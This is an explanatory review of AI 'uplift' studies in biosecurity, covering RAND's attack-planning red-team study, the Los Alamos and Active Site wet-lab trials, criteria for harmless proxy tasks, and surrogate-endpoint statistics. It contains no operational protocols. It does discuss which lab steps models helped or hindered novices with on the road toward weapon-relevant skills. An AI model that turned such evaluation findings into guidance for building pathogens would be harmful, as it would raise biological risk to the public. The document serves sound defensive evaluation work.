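# Harmless proxy tasks as a measure of how much AI improves hands-on laboratory skill

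## What an uplift study measures and why it uses harmless tasks

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. In biosecurity, the field that works to prevent the accidental or deliberate spread of dangerous organisms, researchers use these studies to find out whether AI could help untrained people do the kind of laboratory work a biological weapon would require. The AI systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Because no study may give a novice a dangerous agent to work with, researchers choose a harmless procedure, the proxy task, to stand in for the dangerous one, the target task. Companies and governments increasingly draw on the results when deciding how to release a model, so it matters a good deal how far success at the proxy task carries over to the target task.

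"Uplift" is how much more people can do with AI than with the other resources they would have anyway. If a chatbot repeats a passage that anyone can find with a search engine, it supplies information but no uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines the term in nearly the same way, as what the model adds to a non-expert's capability beyond public tools alone. Others use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at RAND, an American research institute, count any improvement in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute applies the word to harmful tasks and bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model, with no human in the comparison. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*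 (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues, who interviewed 16 people with experience of such experiments, call "human uplift study" a misnomer because some of the studies find no improvement. The name is still used, and the measured uplift can be zero or negative.

### Two arms and three numbers

A typical study randomly assigns participants to one of two groups, or arms. People in the AI arm can use AI and the internet, while those in the internet arm can use only the internet. If participants chose their own arm, the more confident or technically minded might choose AI, and researchers could not separate the effect of their talent from the effect of the AI. With random assignment, the arms differ in talent, patience and earlier experience only by chance, so a difference in success too large to be explained by chance points to AI access as the cause.

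Suppose, to take invented figures, that 200 novices attempt a proxy task.

| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI arm (100 people) | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Internet arm (100 people) | 20 | 80 | 20% |

The risk ratio is the success rate in the AI arm divided by the success rate in the internet arm, here 30% / 20% = 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means the AI arm did worse. The word "risk" comes from medicine, where the event under study is usually an illness or a death.

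A second group of 200 novices would give a somewhat different ratio, and the confidence interval shows how different it might be. One standard formula uses the logarithm of the ratio, which in this example has a standard error of √(1/30 − 1/100 + 1/20 − 1/100), or about 0.25. The 95% interval is then 1.5 × e^(±1.96 × 0.25), or about 0.92 to 2.46. If the study were repeated many times and an interval computed each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true ratio. In practice, people read the interval as the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, here from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

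The p-value is calculated by assuming that AI made no difference to anyone. In that case, the same 50 people would have succeeded in either arm, and chance alone put 30 of them in the AI arm. Random assignment would put 30 or more of them there about 7 times in 100, so the p-value is 0.07. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this result is not significant. That does not show that AI was useless. The best single estimate is still that AI raised the success rate by half, and the same percentages with 1,000 people in each arm would give an interval from 1.28 to 1.75, well above 1, the value that means no difference.

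### From written plans to the laboratory bench

The early studies measured uplift in written plans. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (RAND, January 2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 12 teams of three researchers play malicious groups and write plans for a biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. Within each scenario, one team was randomly assigned the internet only, and the other two had the internet plus one of two language models from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member. Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, rated the feasibility of each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues combined the biological and operational ratings using a geometric mean, the square root of their product, so a plan rated 9 on one and 1 on the other would score 3 rather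 than the ordinary average of 5.

Teams with AI averaged 3.30 and teams without it 3.52, a difference of 0.22 points (p = 0.64). No plan scored in the range the experts labelled satisfactory. With 12 plans to compare, the study could have detected only a large effect, and who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had AI. An extra team of people with long experience of language models had the highest score, 5.24, but fewer experts rated its plan, and those experts skipped the joint review that had lowered the other scores. Mouton and colleagues attributed that team's biology result to careful reading of published papers rather than to the model.

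A larger sample would have made these figures more precise, but they would still have covered only planning. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that their scores leave out the laboratory work, which they expect to be harder. RAND nevertheless announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack, and Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that this went beyond the evidence. He made the same complaint about an OpenAI study that scored how well people could find information. RAND has since published a contrary view by Brent and McKelvey (2025), who argue from a series of examples in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Whether such users could carry out that guidance in a laboratory is a separate question.

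Quiz scores leave the same gap. The leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virus research, as Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. But laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice or personal instruction and which written directions do not fully convey. A recipe can tell a cook to knead the dough until it is elastic, but cooks learn what elastic dough feels like by kneading it. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue that a lack of skill stops untrained people in biology more often than a lack of knowledge does. They therefore distinguish knowledge-based uplift from "real uplift", in which AI raises a beginner's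 practical skill enough for them to perform a complex technical task competently.

To look for real uplift, researchers have to put people in a wet lab, a laboratory where they handle physical samples. Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, took an early step in July 2024, when it began to assess how OpenAI's GPT-4o could help people with standard experimental tasks, according to *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024). In the later Los Alamos pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues split ten employees without laboratory experience into two groups, one with AI and one without. Both groups attempted a common procedure with harmless bacteria, which the team judged a reasonable proxy for work that a malicious actor might find useful. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one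 of the five without. That difference is consistent with uplift, but with only ten people it would also arise fairly often by chance, and the team presented the work as a trial run for the method.

Wet-lab studies test whether people can carry out the work, but participants may handle only a harmless substitute. In a planning study, they can write about the dangerous subject itself because the plan stays on paper. This is one reason to keep running both kinds of study. Gupta and colleagues still had non-experts write attack plans, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. After expert review, they confirmed a material uplift only in the radiological scenarios.

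### The Active Site trial

The largest wet-lab study so far took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, for the research nonprofit Active Site. They randomly assigned 77 to the AI arm, which had access to the leading models of the day from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to the internet arm, where they blocked such models. Participants spent four hours each working day in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. They received safety training but no technical instruction, and staff assessed their samples without knowing which arm each participant belonged to.

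The participants attempted five tasks, from handling small volumes of liquid to producing a harmless virus, which together model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Active Site chose these three because someone who fails any one of them could not construct a virus.

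Four of the 77 people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the internet arm (6.6%) completed all three. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62 and a p-value of 0.759. The interval is consistent with AI having cut completion by three quarters or having multiplied it by more than two and a half. Only nine people succeeded, so two more successes in the AI arm would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. The AI arm had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants.

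A computer-based study from the same period found a larger benefit from AI. Zhang and colleagues set novices difficult biology problems, some of them with up to 13 hours of working time, and gave part of the group access to models of the same generation as those in the Active Site trial. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The bottom of that interval is just above the top of the wet-lab one. The comparison is rough, since one study measured accuracy and the other measured how many people finished a long piece of work. Assignment was also weaker in the computer-based study, where ten of the 57 participants alternated between working with and without AI. Still, a forecast of the wet-lab result based on the computer-based one would have been far too high.

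Hong and colleagues suggest that novices, unlike experts, often cannot spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. They also think that demonstration may convey tacit knowledge better than text. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. In the internet arm, 55.3% of participants succeeded at cell culture with nobody there to teach them, although people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Some know-how that written directions fail to convey may therefore be quite easy to pick up from a video and a few weeks of practice.

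### The chain of inference

*Principles and Guidelines* contains a template for stating a trial's finding without overreach: the population and task, the AI access, the estimated effect with its interval, the comparison, the period, and a warning that anything wider needs more evidence. In that form the Active Site result concerns 153 novices in one laboratory, who over eight weeks completed three core tasks 0.79 times as often (0.24 to 2.62) with mid-2025 AI as with the internet alone. Nobody funds such a trial to learn about those 153 people. The interest lies in what somebody with bad intentions could do, and the argument gets there by way of a chain:

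result on the proxy task → skill of the participants → performance on the target task → capability of a real actor

Randomization supports only the first part of the inference, the estimate of AI's effect on the chosen measure, and strength in one part does not make up for weakness in another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes a well-identified effect on a badly chosen measure as a credible answer to the wrong question.

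"Skill" here means what a person can do with the tools available in their arm of the study, even if someone in the AI arm would be lost without the AI. But other things can distort the success rate. People in the internet arm may consult a chatbot at home, which would hide part of the uplift. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI, raises this danger specifically for this kind of study. In the Active Site trial, four people in the internet arm admitted to occasional AI use, and leaving them out changed no conclusion. In the Los Alamos pilot, experts helped participants who were stuck, which makes it harder to tell whose skill the results reflect. A pass mark can also be so high that nearly everyone fails and real gains go uncounted. Something like this may have happened in the Active Site trial, where the AI arm tended to get further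 through the intermediate steps even though no more of its members finished.

**From skill to the target task.** The dangerous procedure may require abilities that the harmless one did not, or the same abilities at a higher level. Active Site notes that the virus in its trial is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. Hong and colleagues also simplified some tasks and kept them separate, so participants never had to combine them, and a person who can do each part may still fail at the whole. Because of these differences, the success rates overstate how often people would succeed at the target task. The effect on the ratio of success rates between the arms is much harder to guess. AI might help more with a harder task because more can go wrong, or less because its answers become unreliable. Predictive validity is how well results on the proxy task forecast results on the target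 task. Researchers cannot measure it directly here, since that would mean running the target task.

**From the target task to a real actor.** Participants in a trial find the equipment installed and the materials on the shelf. Hong and colleagues did not study acquisition or laboratory setup, and they caution against concluding that their participants could have established a working laboratory by themselves. A real actor would have to do all that, presumably without attracting attention, so in this respect a trial overstates what people could achieve. But a real actor may also have years instead of eight weeks, trained colleagues and a stronger motive than hourly pay. Hong and colleagues also caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, because newer models specialised in biology make fewer errors and novices' ability to get help from AI will probably change as they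 grow used to it. They add that the result may not hold for models with further tools built on top of them. In Paskov and colleagues' terms, this is a problem of external validity, meaning that a causal effect can be real among the people in the study and still not hold for the people whom the decision is about.

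## Choosing the harmless task

Researchers have more control over the proxy task than over anything else in this chain, but they have to choose it before they know how novices will cope. OpenAI (2024) announced a plan with Los Alamos for experts and novices to attempt safe, standard laboratory tasks as proxies for more complex tasks of dual-use concern, meaning work that can serve peaceful or harmful ends. The candidates were getting bacteria to take up foreign DNA, keeping cells alive outside the body, and separating cells. The published pilot used only novices and a task based on the first of these. Afterwards, Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that choosing the procedure is the main technical difficulty in measuring uplift. They argue that a good procedure is safe, resolving, representative, segmented and objective, in that order of importance.

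### The five criteria

The proxy task must be safe, which means that participants handle nothing hazardous and that no likely mistake creates a hazard. The second requirement is stricter, because novices will do things that no trained person would think of. Romero-Severson and colleagues would reject a procedure whose materials are harmless separately but dangerous when mixed, even if the procedure never calls for mixing them. They also want someone to watch the participants at all times, and they recommend a formal ethics review even where the rules do not require it.

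The task should be hard enough that very few people in the internet arm, or none, can finish it. If most of them can finish without AI, few failures are left for AI to turn into successes, and a study may find no uplift even though AI helps.

The task should be **representative**, meaning that the procedure should resemble something an actor would do under a reasonable threat model (a description of who the actor is, what they want and what they have to work with). A task that needs expensive software does not represent what a lone amateur would do. How much AI helps may also depend partly on which machines are used. While the team was developing the study, volunteers using a version of ChatGPT with voice and video repeatedly got instructions to press a red button on machines that had no red button.

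The procedure should divide into parts that participants can attempt even if they failed the previous one. Researchers can then see where people go wrong, and they still get data on every part even if very few participants finish the whole procedure.

**Objective.** Scores should depend as little as possible on an observer's opinion. An instrument reading is better than an observer's note that a participant produced "a high yield".

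The most obvious conflict is between safety and representativeness, since the most representative task would be the dangerous one. Ranking safety first settles that conflict but makes the task somewhat less realistic. Segmentation also reduces realism, because a participant who spoils one stage gets fresh material for the next, while a real actor would have to go back and repeat the work. The Los Alamos team had the most trouble with the conflict between resolving and representative. Much of a malicious actor's work would be routine laboratory work, and novices can often find good instructions for that online. Romero-Severson and colleagues suspect that finding a procedure that meets both criteria would take an immense investment in running volunteers through candidate procedures.

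### The Los Alamos pilot

The pilot had five novices in each arm. The AI arm used the internet and ChatGPT o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Everyone received the same goal, equipment and materials and had to work out a method. The task was to get harmless bacteria to take up a piece of DNA and produce proinsulin, which the body converts into insulin. It took three days, with a pass-or-fail check on each, and participants had two attempts. Specialists helped anyone who was stuck, for example by working with them on another question for the AI.

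| | Internet arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Passed day 1, first attempt | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Passed day 2, first attempt | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Passed day 3, first attempt | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Most of the difference on the first attempt arose on day 2. Nobody failed day 3, but only the four people who passed day 2 reached it, so the figures are weak evidence of how hard day 3 would have been for the other six. In this respect the pilot fell short of the team's own criterion of segmentation. The last row shows why an objective test is worth having, since two people, one in each arm, passed all the daily checks but the laboratory test did not find the product in their samples.

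Romero-Severson and colleagues judged that the task had low resolving power because volunteers without AI could mostly complete it. That judgement depends on counting the second attempt. Four of the five people in the internet arm failed the first time, but three of the five had finished after the second. With 60% succeeding without AI, the risk ratio could not exceed 100/60, or 1.67, even if everyone in the AI arm succeeded. The team also warns against treating these rates as a measure of the task's true difficulty, because the specialists gave so much help. That help may have narrowed the gap between the arms as well as raising both success rates, because helping participants who were stuck was part of what the AI was meant to do.

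### Making a task harder on purpose

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a procedure that fits the threat model and adding obstacles to it, such as limited time, incomplete supplies and mislabelled samples, rather than searching for an ideal procedure. These obstacles might cause problems that people without AI would struggle to diagnose.

Obstacles like these would very probably lower the success rate in the internet arm, but they do not all fit the same threat scenario. Incomplete supplies are easy to justify, because a lone actor with little money may have to make do with whatever is at hand. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe such an actor when they discuss how to define success. A short deadline fits an actor in a hurry, but much of the concern about novices is about people who could keep trying for months. Mislabelled samples are the hardest to justify. Suppliers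 do make mistakes, but planting an error that every participant has to discover gives that skill far more weight than it would probably have in real work.

The advice is also somewhat circular. If researchers choose an obstacle because people without AI will find it hard to diagnose, a higher success rate in the AI arm partly reflects their choice. They could just as easily choose an obstacle that puts the AI arm at a disadvantage, such as a mislabelled tube. A chatbot can't detect the wrong label, and a participant who trusts its advice may spend days investigating the wrong cause. The same underlying procedure could therefore produce a high or low risk ratio, depending on the obstacle. It would be safer to take the obstacles from the threat model and write down the reason for each before testing which arm it favours.

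The Active Site trial used more natural obstacles. Participants received goals without instructions, worked with unexplained equipment, and picked their materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the researchers made the conditions very challenging on purpose. A novice working alone would face most of these difficulties anyway, so they made the task only slightly less realistic, but they also left very few participants able to finish.

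### The Active Site tasks

The five tasks called on rather different abilities. The success rates below cover everyone whom the researchers assigned to an arm.

| Task | Purpose | Main skill it samples | AI arm | Internet arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | Measuring very small volumes of liquid | Steady, accurate handwork | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | Keeping human cells alive over several generations | Sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy | 69% | 55% |
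| Molecular cloning (core) | Joining pieces of DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA | Planning and checking a design, followed by bench work in several stages | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | Getting human cells to make a harmless virus | Combining cell handling with a sound choice of materials | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification (extension) | Measuring how much of a particular RNA a sample contains | Running an instrument and interpreting its data | 10% | 7% |

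Molecular cloning is the least pure test of hand skill. Before they could start at the bench, participants had to work out which pieces of DNA they needed, and the AI models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues found that the AI arm submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet arm but asked for the correct ones at a similar rate. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They report in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so novices were held back by more than a lack of tacit knowledge. They contrast this with a 2026 model that recommends the correct pieces and method. The cloning result therefore seems the most likely of the five to go out of date. Cell culture depends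 more on touch and sight, so it is a better choice for a team that wants to know whether AI can convey tacit knowledge.

The materials met the safety criterion. The human cells had tested negative for human pathogens, the bacteria were a harmless laboratory strain, and the virus causes no disease and cannot multiply on its own. Keeping the tasks separate was also a safety measure. For example, staff supplied ready-made DNA for virus production instead of using the plasmids from the cloning task.

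Because of this precaution, participants did not have to integrate the steps. In a continuous project, a flaw in the DNA might show up only weeks later, when the virus failed to appear, and the worker would have to find out which of several stages had gone wrong. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and a safe trial probably could not have included either. Novices need an approved laboratory with trained safety officers to be ready before they arrive. Choosing from a stock list tested whether participants knew what materials they needed, but not whether they could obtain them. How much these omissions weaken a prediction about the target task depends on whether AI would help with the missing parts as much as with the rest.

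The tasks used separate materials, but participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, which went against the criterion of segmentation. That requirement kept out 34 of the 76 people in the internet arm and 24 of the 77 in the AI arm. Across all participants, the AI arm succeeded at virus production 1.54 times as often as the internet arm. Among those who had passed cell culture, 14 of 53 succeeded with AI (26%) and 9 of 42 without it (21%), a ratio of 1.23. This second comparison could be biased despite randomization, because AI may have helped some weaker participants qualify. Even so, part of the AI arm's lead in virus production probably came from its better results in cell culture. If staff had supplied healthy cells to everyone who failed, all the participants could have attempted virus production.

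### Floor and ceiling effects

A task yields less information when almost everyone fails it (a floor effect) or almost everyone passes it (a ceiling effect). The Active Site trial had a floor effect on its main measure, because only 5 of the 76 people in the internet arm completed the core sequence. If AI had doubled the success rate, about ten people in the AI arm would have finished. On the statistical test that Hong and colleagues used, the result would have been significant only if at least 13 had finished, a rate more than two and a half times the internet arm's.

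Micropipetting left less room to measure an improvement from AI. In the internet arm, 59 of 76 people passed, so even if everyone in the AI arm had passed, the ratio of the two pass rates would have been only 1.29. For cell culture, which 42 of the 76 passed, the highest possible ratio was 1.81.

The difficulty of a task affects the chance of seeing the same benefit. Suppose that AI doubled the odds of success (the number of successes divided by the number of failures) on all three measures.

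| | Internet arm | AI arm if the odds doubled | Extra successes among 77 people | Typical chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 6.6% | 12.3% | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 71.2% | 12.3 | 4.4 |
| Micropipetting | 77.6% | 87.4% | 7.5 | 3.7 |

The last column is the standard deviation of the number of successes among 77 people when AI makes no difference. The extra successes are about 2.8 times that standard deviation for cell culture, but only about twice it for the core sequence and micropipetting. AI may not double the odds on every task, but the example shows why a task of middling difficulty is usually best for detecting a moderate effect.

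The cell culture result counts against the criterion of resolution as Romero-Severson and colleagues state it. By their standard, the core sequence was close to ideal because hardly anyone could finish it without AI, and cell culture was far too easy. Yet cell culture gave the clearest sign of uplift on any single task. The AI arm's success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher than the internet arm's (p = 0.059), and the difference was statistically significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (p = 0.025). A task that almost nobody can do without AI is a good choice if researchers expect a dramatic effect, such as raising novices' success rate from almost zero to half, but a poor one for detecting a modest effect. If nobody in the internet arm succeeds, the risk ratio cannot be calculated.

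Part of the floor effect came from requiring success at several tasks. If novices had an even chance at each of three unrelated tasks, only one in eight would pass them all. Active Site describes the chance of completing the core sequence as the product of the chances for the separate tasks, but this underestimates completion in the internet arm. The three rates there multiply to about 1.2%, or fewer than one of 76 participants. Five finished, because success was concentrated in the same people and everyone who produced the virus had already passed cell culture. A team planning a similar study needs to know how strongly success on one task correlates with success on another, as well as how hard each task is.

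### What pilot testing should have caught

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues ran simulations that assumed the following success rates in the internet arm.

| Core task | Planned | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18.4% |
| Virus production | 42% | 11.8% |

The planned success rate for cell culture was almost exactly right, yet Hong and colleagues write in their discussion of the results that success at cell culture was much higher than anticipated. They may have had in mind the common expectation that novices would need a mentor. The planned rates for the other two tasks were more than three times too high.

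Hong and colleagues say that the procedures proved considerably harder for novices than expert consultation and pilot testing had suggested. More consultation might not have helped. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet arm would complete the core sequence, but 6.6% did. The 17 virologists, who presumably knew the work best, gave a median of 30%, while superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, gave 8%. The groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance, but people who have done a procedure for years may forget how many ways there are to get it wrong.

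A pilot with novices would have been a better guide. Out of twenty novices, about 12 should have succeeded at cloning if the planning figure had been right, but only about 4 at the rate later observed in the trial. Twenty people are enough to tell those two rates apart fairly reliably. They are too few to measure success at the whole core sequence, because at a true rate of 6.6% there is about a one-in-four chance that none of them would finish. A pilot therefore has to measure the tasks separately and record who passes each one. It also has to give people roughly as long as the full study will, or slow progress may look like failure.

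Researchers could have found some problems without testing novices. At Los Alamos, a technician did the task beforehand, which showed that it would work with the materials provided, but not how hard a beginner would find it. A similar rehearsal at Active Site might have revealed that participants would receive too little DNA to reach the original pass mark for virus production. Hong and colleagues cut that mark to a fifth of its original level after the trial, before they knew which results belonged to which arm, and based the new mark on what their own staff had achieved. Only testing with beginners could have revealed the micropipetting problem. So few participants passed at first that on the second day the researchers added an easier standard for moving on to the next tasks.

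A team of four spent more than a year on work that included designing and piloting the tasks, according to an account by one of the trial's co-authors published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The whole trial cost $1.9 million. The co-author considers the success rate of novices without AI one of the most useful results, because experts had disagreed widely about it. A team that repeats these tasks with similar participants can now plan from the observed success rates, and can decide before the study begins to simplify cloning or allow more time for it.

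## Testing whether the harmless task predicts the dangerous one

A proxy task can meet every design criterion and still poorly predict performance on the target task. The usual way to check a prediction is to compare it with the outcome. A university, for example, can compare students' entrance exam scores with the grades they later earn, and if the two are unrelated, the exam has no predictive validity. For a proxy task, the outcome is how people with and without AI perform at the target task, which nobody is allowed to observe. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as medical research on stand-in measures and how similar the results of different harmless tasks are.

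Performance on a proxy task might also predict which novices are most likely to succeed at the target task but still mislead researchers about how much AI would help them. An uplift study needs to estimate AI's effect accurately, which is harder than predicting who will succeed.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Researchers running drug trials often cannot wait for deaths or heart attacks, so they measure a surrogate endpoint, an earlier sign such as blood pressure that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Under the definition that the statistician Ross Prentice set out in 1989, quoted in *Informed decision-making*, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists four criteria that follow from this definition, and they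 are easy to apply to an uplift study.

| Prentice's criterion | Equivalent in an uplift study | Can researchers check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment affects the true outcome | AI changes the success rate on the target task | No |
| The treatment affects the surrogate | AI changes the success rate on the proxy task | Yes |
| The true outcome depends on the surrogate | People who pass the proxy task differ from those who fail it in their chance at the target task | No |
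| For a given surrogate result, the treatment makes no further difference to the true outcome | Among people with the same proxy result, those with AI do no better or worse at the target task than those without | No |

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows what can happen when the last criterion fails. In the 1980s doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and that certain drugs suppressed the extra beats. From 1986 to 1989, CAST tested whether the drugs also saved lives, with more than 1,700 patients at 27 centres. The investigators randomized only patients whose extra beats had already responded to a drug, so the treatment had succeeded by the surrogate measure before the comparison began. Of the 755 patients who took one of two drugs in the trial, 63 died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).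 The drugs did suppress a real warning sign, but they also affected the heart in other ways, and the net result was more deaths.

AI could in principle produce the same pattern. Suppose that 40% of novices pass a proxy task with AI and 20% pass without it, and that nobody who fails the proxy task could do the target task. If half of those who pass in each arm would succeed at the target task, the success rates there would be 20% and 10%, and the proxy task would have predicted the risk ratio exactly. But people who passed with AI may have learned less, and the AI may make more mistakes on harder material. If only 20% of those who passed with AI would succeed at the target task, AI would lower the success rate there from 10% to 8%, despite doubling it on the proxy task. The proxy task can also understate the benefit of AI. If AI helps with parts of the target task that the proxy task lacks,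 and 80% of those who passed with AI would succeed, the true risk ratio would be 3.2 rather than 2.

Statisticians call the reversal the surrogate paradox. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* warns that meeting Prentice's criteria does not rule it out, because something else may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. In an uplift study, patience or general ability could influence both. A complete reversal is probably less likely with AI than with a heart drug, since a person can stop following bad advice. Misestimating the size of the effect is much more likely, and Prentice's definition does little to prevent this because it concerns whether an effect exists, not how large it is.

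Few surrogates meet the standard, even where researchers can observe the true outcome. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the main requirement very high and probably unrealistic, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use. Medical statisticians can instead collect many trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and check whether large effects on one go with large effects on the other. Uplift researchers have no such trials. Even if they did, they would have to keep repeating the comparison, because a marker can meet the criteria for one intervention and fail them for another. A proxy task that predicted the effect of a 2025 chatbot might not predict the effect of a later model that makes different mistakes.

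### From the simulator to the operating room

Surgical training is a more encouraging precedent, because researchers have followed people from the stand-in task to the real one. In *Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance* (2002), Seymour, Gallagher and colleagues randomly assigned 16 surgical residents to standard training with or without simulator practice. The eight in the simulator group practised until they reached a level set by experienced surgeons. Each of the 16 then took part in removing a patient's gallbladder by keyhole surgery, and reviewers scored videos of the operations without knowing who had used the simulator. The simulator group averaged 1.19 errors per operation, compared with 7.38 for the others, and completed the dissection 29% faster.

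*Effect of virtual reality training on laparoscopic surgery* (Larsen, Soerensen and colleagues, 2009) reports a similar benefit in a trial with 21 trainee gynaecologists. The simulator group took a median of 12 minutes to operate, and the control group took 24. The simulator group's median score was typical of surgeons who had done 20 to 50 such operations, while the control group's was typical of surgeons who had done fewer than five.

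The evidence is weaker than it looks from these figures. *Virtual reality training for surgical trainees in laparoscopic surgery* (Nagendran, Gurusamy and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the randomized trials and found eight, with 109 trainees in total. In the three trials that could be pooled, with 49 participants, simulator training shortened the operation by about 12 minutes (95% confidence interval 8 to 15) compared with no extra training. The reviewers judged all eight trials to be at high risk of bias. The trials reported only operating time and how well the surgeon performed, which are themselves proxies for patient outcomes.

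The surgical simulator trials show that skill at an artificial task can carry over to a real one when the movements and instruments are much the same. They were possible because the residents were going to operate anyway, with an experienced surgeon ready to take over. The dangerous task has no equivalent of a supervised first operation. Simulator designers can also drop an exercise if the skill doesn't transfer, but the designers of a proxy task never find out whether it does. And the residents operated without the simulator, so the trials measured what they had learned. A novice with AI would still have it during the dangerous task, where it may be more or less useful than it was on the proxy.

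Researchers can at least check whether AI's effect on one harmless task predicts its effect on another. The Active Site trial is a small example. It used the same novices in the same laboratory throughout, although the AI arm gained access to two newer models in the final weeks. The risk ratio was 1.05 for micropipetting, 1.25 for cell culture, 0.85 for molecular cloning and 1.54 for virus production. So few people succeeded at the last two tasks that chance could explain the spread, but each ratio would have been a poor predictor of the next. A larger study could test this properly by recording a prediction from the short tasks before participants begin a longer one. Accurate predictions would make it more believable that results on a harmless task help predict results on a harder one, though the step to the dangerous task would remain untested.

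### When two harmless tasks disagree

Agreement between different kinds of proxy would also be reassuring, but the two largest studies of novices using mid-2025 models had different results. Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit on computer-based biology tasks, while Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit in the wet lab.

The gap between the computer-based and wet-lab results is somewhat smaller than it appears from the headline numbers. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of successes per failure in the two groups. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half. The wet-lab odds ratio for the core sequence is 0.78, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.2 to 3.0, which overlaps slightly with the computer-based study's interval of 2.63 to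 6.87. A rough test of the difference between the two odds ratios still gives a p-value of about 0.02, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

The average also hides large differences among the computer-based tasks.

| Computer-based task | Mean score without AI | Mean score with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% |
| A biology coding task | 17% | 78% |
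| Long-Form Virology, an extended design problem | 58% | 53% |

Long-Form Virology was the only one of the eight benchmarks on which novices with AI did not outperform those without it. It was also the only one for which the researchers gave participants the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this meant participants mainly had to read rather than search for information. If they are right, much of AI's advantage on the other benchmarks came from finding the relevant information. People in the wet-lab trial had eight weeks to find it themselves, so finding it faster would have helped them less. The evidence is only suggestive, because participants accidentally received incomplete instructions for Long-Form Virology and the models sometimes refused to help.

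A more convincing explanation is that an AI model can answer a test question by itself. On a molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49%, while novices using them scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, models alone scored 61% and novices using them scored 42%. Novices could therefore have gained a good deal just by copying, so their scores partly measure the model's ability. Of the novices with AI, 80.5% reported that it had given them direct answers to key questions. In a wet lab, a novice with a perfect answer still has to do the physical work, so the model's ability affects the result only through what the novice manages to do with it.

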